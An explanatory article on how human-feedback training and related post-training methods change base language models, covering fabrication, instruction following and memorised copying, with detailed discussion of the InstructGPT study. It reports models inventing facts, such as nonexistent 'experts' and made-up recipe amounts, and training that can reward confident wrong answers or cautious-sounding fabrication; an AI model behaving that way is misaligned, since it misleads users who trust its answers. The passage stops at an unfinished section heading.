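# How human-feedback training changes a language model: fabrication, instruction following and copying in base and chat models

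## What a base model is and what human-feedback training changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a chat model, such as ChatGPT, which replies to users as an assistant. The post-training method that became famous with ChatGPT is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and training then makes the kinds of answers they prefer more probable.

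Chat models have two well-known faults that seem opposite. They state made-up things as fact, and they sometimes reproduce other people's text word for word. Whether RLHF reduces or worsens either fault depends on what the network could already do and what the training rewards.

### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the network receives real text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An optimiser then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that define the network, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. It does not measure truth or helpfulness, so training rewards predicting a popular falsehood just as it rewards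 predicting a fact.

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. In an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a model given "The dog barked at the" may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A decoding rule picks one token and appends it, and the model predicts again from the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so on the same hardware a prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the model might continue "Harry" with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another, even though its weights haven't changed.

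A base model therefore treats a question as the beginning of a document. On the web, answers often follow questions, but so do further questions, as on an exam sheet, and remarks about why the question matters. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, counts all of these as valid continuations. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's unreliability partly to its training on next-word prediction and gives an example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 continued the prompt as if it were a worksheet, producing a list of similar requests that began with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

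A larger and newer base model behaves much the same way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a calendar entry for 2009, the kind of text that surrounds such a sentence on a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, also named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped. But Tülu 3 had gone through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison can't show which of them taught it to stop.

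The quality of a base model's answer also depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells a story from a writer known as Janus, in which a user got a poor reply from a GPT model, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. This is a single anecdote, but it fits how a base model works, because the second prompt made a clever answer the likelier continuation. Chat models, by contrast, don't always continue the text they are given. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a project to build collections of machine-written text, needed long continuations of existing passages, but its chat models tended to analyse or summarise the passage unless a prompt told them to continue it.

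The label "base model" has become less precise over time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that all the Qwen2.5 base models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, already answered questions like chat models, even without the special markers that normally separate a user's turn from the reply. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 61.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems without those markers and 33.0% with them. The paper suggests that Alibaba had mixed question-and-answer text into pretraining. If so, a comparison that starts from such a model will understate the effect of post-training, because pretraining had already produced some of that effect.

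### Stored text and new text

Training leaves a model with a set of probabilities, not a searchable archive. Lemley and Cooper explain that nobody can generally point to the numbers in the weights that correspond to a given document, and even the people who build a model typically don't know precisely what it retained. For most passages, the probabilities reflect only general patterns of language and subject matter, but for some, one continuation is so much more likely than any other at every step that ordinary generation writes the passage out. Memorisation means that a piece of training text can be recovered from the weights in this way. Verbatim reproduction occurs when a model outputs a long stretch of such text word for word, or nearly so.

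A language model rarely copies a long passage by accident, because the probability of generating a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that 50 tokens at 90% each have a combined probability of only about 0.5%, and 100 tokens about 0.0027%. A model that merely predicts English well will almost never produce 50 particular tokens in a row. The team gave each model 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extracted if that probability reached 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

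By that measure, most of the 14 models did not memorise most of the 200 books. One exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, which had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. A deterministic procedure recovered a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from the model, using the book's first few words as a prompt. Cooper and colleagues tested only models that continue text, so their figures describe base models and don't show how much a chat version would reproduce. Repetition in the training data is one reason models memorise some passages. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), one model's rate of exact continuation was 48.5% for passages that occurred ten or more times and 0.9% for those that occurred once, though only 26 prompts were in the first group.

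A model produces a correct date, an invented reference and a page copied from a novel by the same process of repeatedly predicting and sampling the next token. It has no separate mode for copying. Post-training changes the probabilities in that process, so a change meant to affect one kind of output can also affect the others.

### The three steps of RLHF

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Human raters preferred it to the original. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's three steps.

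**Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining and changes only the text, which now consists of requests followed by the kind of reply an assistant should give. Afterward, the model mostly answers questions, whereas a base model might respond to a question by listing more questions.

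**The reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs OpenAI trained a second network, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(reward of winner − reward of loser), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

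The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other and large when it scores below. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of human preference, in which the difference between two rewards determines how often a person will prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 0 means an even split, 1 means 73% to 27%, and 2 means 88% to 12%. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model learns which answers these people preferred, so an error that none of them noticed does not lower an answer's reward.

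**Reinforcement learning.** OpenAI then took 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all. The model wrote an answer to each, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the weights to raise the score. The quantity it maximises is the average, over prompts and sampled answers, of

reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / its probability under the SFT model).

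The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the number β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so a model that strays far can produce strange text that scores highly by mistake. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) also show, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, that without the penalty the ideal solution puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. For the final InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary pretraining updates into this stage to keep performance on standard language tests from falling.

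### What the reward does to an answer's probability

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in this form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of the same product over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The "old" probability is the one after SFT, because reinforcement learning starts there. Z cancels when two answers are compared, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(difference in reward/β). This training reweights answers that the model could already give, so an answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward.

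Suppose a user asks a factual question. The model can answer correctly, fabricate (state made-up content as fact, which most of the literature calls hallucination) or abstain (say "I don't know" or otherwise decline for lack of knowledge). Suppose the old probabilities are 0.2 for the right answer, 0.7 for a confident wrong answer and 0.1 for "I don't know", and β is 0.5.

A rater who barely notices errors might produce rewards of 1 for the right answer, 0.8 for the wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know". Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, this rater prefers the right answer to the wrong one only 55% of the time, and the wrong answer to "I don't know" 69% of the time. The multipliers exp(reward/β) are 7.39, 4.95 and 1. Multiplying them by the old probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gives 1.478, 3.467 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum, 5.045, gives new probabilities of 29.3%, 68.7% and 2.0%.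 A rater who checks facts might instead produce rewards of 1, −1 and 0.2, and the same calculation then gives 85.8%, 5.5% and 8.7%.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward, careless rater | New probability | Reward, careful rater | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.20 | 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.858 |
| Wrong but confident | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.687 | −1 | 0.055 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 0.087 |

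With the careless rater, the right answer gains a little probability, nearly all of it from "I don't know", which loses four fifths of its own. The wrong answer hardly changes and remains the most likely reply. If the rater could not tell right from wrong, so that both answers received a reward of 1, the wrong answer would rise to 0.77. With the careful rater, the wrong answer nearly disappears. The algorithm, the starting model and β are the same in every case, so the same procedure can entrench or suppress fabrication, depending on which errors the raters catch.

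The difference between the two raters is larger when the model has no right answer to give. Suppose the wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.9 and "I don't know" with 0.1. The careful rater's rewards raise the probability of "I don't know" to 0.55, while the careless rater's lower it to 0.02.

Weakening the penalty by lowering β amplifies whatever ranking the reward contains, including its mistakes. At β = 0.1, the careless rater's slight preference for the truth would be enough to raise the right answer's probability to 0.68. If the two rewards were swapped, so that the rater slightly preferred the wrong answer, the wrong answer's probability would be 0.96.

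All of this describes an ideal outcome for a single prompt. Real training adjusts one set of weights that serves every prompt, uses some tens of thousands of examples, and stops well short of the optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, whatever its weights. They add that their account doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if it never does so, which is why Goldberg suggests teaching some abstention by demonstration first.

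A chat model's response to a question that nobody rated depends on how the model generalises from the answers that were rewarded. From the same answers, it might learn to state facts only where its internal evidence for them is strong, or it might learn a confident tone and use it everywhere. Both behaviours would score well on prompts where the model happened to be right. Only experiments on new questions can show which behaviour training produces, because the formula is consistent with both.

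### Later variants

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same ideal result with less machinery. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula above to express the reward through the probabilities themselves: it equals β × log(new probability/old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the pairwise loss and the extra term cancels, because the winner and the loser share a prompt. What remains is a loss computed directly on preferred and rejected answers:

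loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of winner − β × log-ratio of loser),

where each log-ratio compares the model in training with its starting point. No separate reward model is needed, and no sampling of fresh answers during training. Raters who overlook errors will mislead DPO just as they mislead RLHF, since the preferences enter in the same way.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics answer is correct. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the Tülu 3 models. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the reweighting formula holds here too, and the only difference from RLHF is where the reward comes from. The Tülu team applied this stage to a DPO model and tested the model before and after, which isolates the stage's effect.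 For the model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 56.1 to 55.0. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Adding the preference-based reward model's scores to the automatic check made results noisier and, on GSM8K, worse.

Developers now use these methods in sequence. The Tülu 3 recipe, as Lambert summarises it, starts with about a million demonstrations, moves on to about a million preference pairs, and ends with a short stage of training with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. Several 2026 recipes train multiple specialist models by reinforcement learning, then distil them into one. Lambert thinks light post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, but doubts that this remains true as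 reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computation.

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model measures the combined effect of all the training stages between them, so it doesn't show how much RLHF contributed, if anything. To attribute a change to a single stage, a study has to test the model immediately before and immediately after that stage.

### Three kinds of request

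Whether copying or making things up counts as a fault depends on what the user asked for. Goldberg distinguishes three ways of using a language model and argues that one of them calls for reinforcement learning.

In a text-grounded request, the user supplies a document and asks for a summary, a translation or an answer based on it. The user wants all the content of the output to be copied from the document, though the wording can be new. Adding information that the document doesn't contain is closed-domain fabrication, even if the information is true. Ouyang and colleagues count only this kind of fabrication when they report how often their models "hallucinate".

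Knowledge-seeking requests, such as a question about the common causes of flu, come with no document, so the model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining. If it learned nothing reliable about the subject, the useful reply is to say that it doesn't know. The model can normally use its own wording, but quotations and references must be exact.

A user who asks for creative writing wants the model to make things up. A story in which a bear befriends a seal at the beach contains no fabrication, because nobody is stating it as fact. The fault to look for in creative writing is copying a long passage from someone else's work.

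InstructGPT's reward model scored responses to all three kinds of request with a single number. Of the prompts behind its training data, about 57% were open-ended generation and brainstorming, 12.4% were open questions with no supplied text, and 4.2% were summarisation. So most of the human comparisons that shaped the reward came from requests where the model was often supposed to make something up.

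## GPT-3 and InstructGPT, 2022: the first direct comparison

In January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 with InstructGPT as the default model for developers. Ouyang and colleagues had compared the two models directly, along with the training stages between them. Both models are now obsolete, and their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The study still matters because it tested the stages separately, and because people arguing over whether RLHF causes or cures fabrication later went back to one of its bar charts.

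### Five versions of one model

The team worked at three sizes: 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, or weights. At each size they compared five versions:

- GPT-3 as it came out of pretraining.
- GPT-3 with a worked prompt, a fixed passage containing examples, which went in front of every request to put the model into "an instruction-following mode". Two of the authors held a competition to write it, an hour each, and the passage that earned the highest reward-model score won.
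- SFT, which is GPT-3 after training on the contractors' demonstrations.
- PPO, the version that also went through reinforcement learning.
- PPO-ptx, the same with ordinary pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning. This is the version that the paper calls InstructGPT.

The 40 or so contractors wrote most of the 13,000 demonstration prompts themselves, because few customers sent instructions to plain GPT-3. Customers supplied four fifths of the 33,000 ranking prompts and all 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Training on this data took much less computation than pretraining. The 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is 10^15 operations a second for a day) and InstructGPT took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

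In the main test, contractors judged answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it attempted the right task and whether it made anything up. Most of these contractors had also produced the training data, so the models might have learned their personal tastes. To check this, the team hired workers who had produced none of the data, and these workers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts also came from people using an early InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

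The SFT model whose outputs the judges saw had gone through the demonstrations 16 times. Reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model, which had gone through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Every comparison between SFT and the reinforcement-learning models, including PPO, therefore gives a close but not exact measure of the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Following instructions

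Judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, at the same size, 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt containing worked examples, so an hour of prompt-writing closed a good part of the gap. Judges also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

From worst to best, the versions ranked as expected: GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prompt, SFT, and then the two PPO models, which were close to each other. People preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B SFT model 73.4% of the time. This is the study's best estimate of how much reinforcement learning added to people's satisfaction, though the mismatch in starting models makes it less reliable.

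The yes-or-no ratings also favored InstructGPT, which attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and more often obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. About a quarter of the ranking prompts contained such a constraint. OpenAI also reported that judges considered 81.1% of GPT-3's answers suitable for a customer assistant, compared with 88.0% for SFT and 90.2% for InstructGPT. Most of the gain on this measure came from the demonstrations. InstructGPT still did worse when a prompt contained several constraints, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

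The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also trained the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which recast academic language tasks as instructions. Both models did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Judges preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the collections' lean towards tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

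The paper prints some outputs from the two models side by side. The authors chose the prompts to make a point but did not select among the outputs. One prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments in French, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT wrote the story in French, although more than 96% of its post-training data was in English. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote a story mostly in English, and GPT-3 produced a string of unrelated questions, including whether the reader had any regrets in life.

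Another prompt shows a few lines of code and asks what one of the lists in it is for. GPT-3 printed four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper might, and stopped. InstructGPT answered in full sentences, but its answer was not quite right. Over repeated tries, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. This fits OpenAI's account that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and makes them easier to reach.

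### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax", and it worried them because a developer who cares about those tests would have a reason to keep using the untrained model. These are the scores of the 175B models when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
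|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (passages that need some arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

RLHF does not cause all of the performance loss. On DROP, nearly all of the loss appears after SFT, while on translation and SQuADv2, most of it appears only in the PPO model. Some of the loss may reflect style, since SQuADv2 and DROP score an answer by the words it shares with a short reference answer, so a correct but chatty reply loses points.

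PPO-ptx addressed these losses by also training on GPT-3's original training text. Each step combined two adjustments, one to raise the reward and one, with a weight of 27.8, to make passages from that text more probable. This restored most of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The DROP score recovered only when the prompt included worked examples, rising from 27.8 to 33.3, compared with 35.3 for GPT-3. Judges liked the answers about as much as before.

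The team also tested a seemingly simpler fix, a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model. On the 1.3B model, they measured drift from GPT-3 itself and raised the penalty to a hundred times its usual strength. The scores did not recover, and the reward fell sharply.

### Making things up

The paper's main figures on fabrication come from closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where judges found information that was not in the supplied text in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

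In one of the printed samples, the prompt gives a news passage about unemployment claims and asks for one bullet point of good news and one of bad. GPT-3 instead continued the article, adding statistics and a quotation from a named economist that were not in the passage. InstructGPT wrote the two bullet points, but the first said that recent job gains might have exceeded those of earlier months, whereas the passage says that they had slowed. (The contractor's model answer also contained an error, giving 860,000 for a figure of 866,000.) This is only one sample, but it suggests that a good part of GPT-3's 41% came from not doing the task. A model that only learned to attempt a summary when asked would fabricate less by this measure, without having become more careful about facts.

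The other test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it contains nothing false. Even "I have no comment" passes, so the test also counts answers that are both truthful and informative. The preprint's introduction says InstructGPT gave such answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The results section, which relies on human judges, reports "small but significant improvements" and says the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues changed the introduction's phrase to "more often".

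The likely cause appears in the acknowledgements, which credit Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, with pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the PPO models. Those scores came from models trained to mark the answers, and they rose from 25.1% to 68.9% for the 175B models. The human result is more trustworthy, so the improvement was real but small.

The automatic scores are still useful for comparing how often the versions left questions unanswered. The table gives the percentages for the 175B models, first with a plain question-and-answer prompt and then with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

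| Version | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful, with instruction | Truthful and informative, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
| SFT | 51.5 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| PPO | 75.5 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 58.8 |
| PPO-ptx | 71.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

With the plain prompt, about 24% of the SFT model's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 0.3% of the PPO model's. When the prompt told the models to hold back, these shares rose to 65% and 36%. So with the plain prompt, the SFT model often avoided falsehood by not really answering, while the PPO model almost always gave an answer. This is roughly what one would expect from raters who mark down "I don't know", but the automatic marker has a known bias, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

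Mixing pretraining text into PPO training, as PPO-ptx does, seems to have made the model less truthful. At 1.3 billion parameters, 52.4% of the PPO model's answers to the plain prompt were truthful and informative by the automatic score, compared with 28.5% of the PPO-ptx model's. Pretraining text contains popular falsehoods, so training on it again could well bring them back. Ouyang and colleagues warn more generally that the mix may make bad behaviour more likely if the pretraining data contains it.

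The best-known sample in the paper shows a kind of fabrication that neither measure was designed to catch. The prompt asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 generated a mock-Zen dialogue in which the flavour of enlightenment is that of smelly feet. InstructGPT's response began with a statement that there was no clear answer, then listed theories, including that "some experts believe" eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The response ended with a caveat that no hard scientific evidence supported any of these theories.

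Both replies are nonsense, but only InstructGPT's could mislead anyone, because it reads like a cautious summary of research. The experts it mentions don't exist. Under the labelling instructions for the final evaluations, a good answer to a question with a false premise should reject the premise, not merely call the matter unclear. The InstructGPT paper suggests that the training prompts may have contained too few such questions for the model to learn to do this.

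The InstructGPT researchers have a different explanation for the hedging. They had told the contractors to reward "epistemic humility", so the reward model may have learned to score cautious wording highly wherever it appeared. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, listed the factors involved, and then said the pumpkin might be obliterated. GPT-3 answered the same question by claiming that the pumpkin was a strong magnet. In the answer about socks, InstructGPT used the same cautious tone for something it had made up, so the tone didn't indicate whether the content was sound.

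### Did RLHF bring fabrication back?

The bar chart that caused the argument also includes the SFT model, which has the lowest bar. According to OpenAI's announcement, judges found closed-domain fabrication in 41.4% of answers from GPT-3, 7.8% from SFT and 17.2% from InstructGPT. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why the InstructGPT figure is lower than the paper's 21%. The announced figures seem to show that demonstrations removed most of the fabrication and reinforcement learning then brought some of it back.

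Following a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, Goldberg had argued for the popular theory that supervised training teaches a model to make things up and that reinforcement learning corrects this. In April 2023, a reader with the username eminorhan replied under the essay that a chart in the InstructGPT paper showed the reverse, and that Schulman was one of the paper's authors. Another reader, tomatopuree, called the chart misleading because it pools the three model sizes. The appendix separates them, and tomatopuree read it as showing that SFT fabricated less than InstructGPT only at 175 billion parameters, and that this lead was smaller than InstructGPT's leads in attempting the right task, obeying constraints and being appropriate for a customer assistant.

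That reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's numbers if they are pooled across model sizes. The gap between 17.2% and 7.8% is 9.4 points. If SFT had no lead at the two smaller sizes, and each size counted equally, its lead at 175 billion would have to be at least 28 points, which is a large margin. But the fabrication figures may not be pooled. OpenAI describes its whole table as combined across sizes, yet the toxicity scores in it are identical to those the paper's appendix gives for the 175B models alone. If the fabrication figures also belong to the 175B models, tomatopuree could be right about the smaller ones. Either way, both readers accepted that SFT fabricated less at the largest size, so pooling can't account for the whole result.

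Length is a more plausible explanation. The contractors' demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens on the prompts they wrote themselves and 39 on customers' prompts. A model that imitates them will tend to be brief, and a brief answer has little room for additions. In another example from the paper, the task is to write a shopping list from a recipe that gives no amounts for most of its ingredients. The contractor's demonstration names nine ingredients without amounts. InstructGPT invented amounts, listing eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms.

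Judges marked each answer as containing fabrication or not, regardless of its length, which works against longer answers. If every sentence carried the same independent risk of an invented detail, a rate of 7.8% for SFT would become 17.2% for a model whose answers were about 2.3 times as long. The paper gives the lengths of the demonstrations but not of the models' answers, so readers can't confirm from it that InstructGPT's were that much longer. A separate toxicity test offers a hint that SFT's answers were short. The SFT model was the least toxic and also the least preferred in that test, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be writing "very short or degenerate responses".

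If length explains the gap, RLHF is still partly responsible. The team told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness while collecting the training data, and reversed the order only for the final evaluations. A reward model built on those rankings would probably favour fuller answers, which are more likely to contain something that the source text does not. Someone who reads a summary is exposed to all of its errors, whatever the rate per sentence. Even so, most judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to SFT's. It is uncertain how much of the 9.4 points reinforcement learning added, because it started from a different SFT model, whose fabrication rate the paper does not give.

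None of this settles the disagreement with Goldberg, whose argument concerns questions that a model must answer from memory. In a closed-domain task, the supplied text contains the facts, so the model can avoid fabrication by sticking to it, a judge can check the answer against it, and a demonstration need not include information the model doesn't have. Training on such demonstrations could make a model more faithful to a supplied document but also more willing to invent answers when it has no document, and the chart would show only the improvement. TruthfulQA does test recall, but on misconceptions, where many people have written down the wrong answer. Neither test would have detected InstructGPT making up a reference, or a birth date for an obscure composer, in reply to an ordinary question.

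## Getting a base model to follow instructions without feedback training

People much preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but giving GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples closed a good part of the gap without changing its weights. So it is unclear how much RLHF teaches a model to follow instructions, rather than bringing out an ability it already has.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for post-training, only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already produce an assistant's reply, just as it can produce an exam sheet or a forum thread, and post-training makes the assistant's reply the default.

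If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough. The team made LIMA by training LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, using SFT and no human preferences. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, 200 were written by the team, and 50 came from an academic collection. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

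This doesn't show that RLHF is unnecessary. DaVinci003 and LIMA started from different base models, and Zhou and colleagues never tested what RLHF would add to LIMA. The 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time. LIMA was also weaker where it had few training examples. Only 13 of its training prompts were harmful or toxic, and it responded safely to just 6 of the 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

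### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a chat model answer a question by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. They called a token unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

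Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens from Llama 2 Chat 7B were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. The remaining 8% or so were shifted, though the paper gives 5% to 7% for the three pairs of models it compared. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Here", or part of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were mostly unshifted. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

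The three pairs allow a rough comparison of training stages. Llama 2 Chat had both SFT and RLHF, while Mistral Instruct and Vicuna, which was built on the same base model as Llama 2 Chat, had only SFT. All three had a similar share of shifted tokens and many of the same shifted words, so by this measure RLHF had no obvious effect beyond that of SFT.

But the measure makes base models look more capable than they are, because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's own preceding words. Once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", the most likely continuation is an answer, but a base model might never write that opening. The small percentage of tokens on which the models differ also adds up to about 45 in a 200-token answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak engine might agree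 with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

If a base model mainly lacks the right opening, a prompt should be able to supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's style. Automatic judges, mainly GPT-4, scored the responses from 1 to 5. The Llama 2 70B base model averaged 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for the chat version. At 7 billion parameters, URIAL raised the base model's average from 2.90 to 4.33, still below the chat version's 4.47. The researchers modelled the sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may have raised the scores GPT-4 gave.

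### Instruction following as a side effect

Hewitt and colleagues tested how poor the training could be and still produce a model that follows instructions. First they trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers with the prompts deleted, so the data never paired a request with its reply. An automatic judge preferred this model's answers to those of a normally trained version 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model without either kind of training won 2.4% of the time.

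The base model must therefore have learned the connection in pretraining. In a direct test, it gave a prompt's own answer a higher probability than another prompt's answer 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the normally trained version. It probably fails to follow instructions because it gives other kinds of text, such as a further question, a higher probability than either answer. Prompting experiments also suggest that models learn the connection in pretraining. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that Mistral 7B scored 6.52 out of 10 with no examples in its prompt, 6.94 with three sample answers alone, and 6.99 with the questions included.

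Hewitt's team then trained versions of the model, each on a single narrow task. The version trained only on poems still wrote ordinary answers to other requests, and won 22.9% of comparisons with the normally trained version. The one trained on school mathematics won 23.7%, but the one trained on chess won only 2.1%, because it answered almost everything with a chess game.

Finally, they left the weights alone and adjusted the base model's token probabilities with three handwritten rules:

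- Make the end of the answer more probable as the answer grows longer.
- Penalise tokens that the answer has already used.
- Raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. One of them is "I", which the base model often used to begin a mistaken refusal.

With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. The calculation that applies the rules has the same form as the one for RLHF's ideal result, except that the rules score one token at a time, while RLHF's reward scores a whole answer.

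Getting a base model to reply well to requests takes considerably more than the very little needed to make it reply at all. A model with a 24% win rate still loses about three in four comparisons, and the opponent here was fine-tuned on only LIMA's thousand examples, with no RLHF. Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of the three answers they printed from the rule-based model really good, though they said many others were more reasonable.

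### How much of the change fits in the last layer

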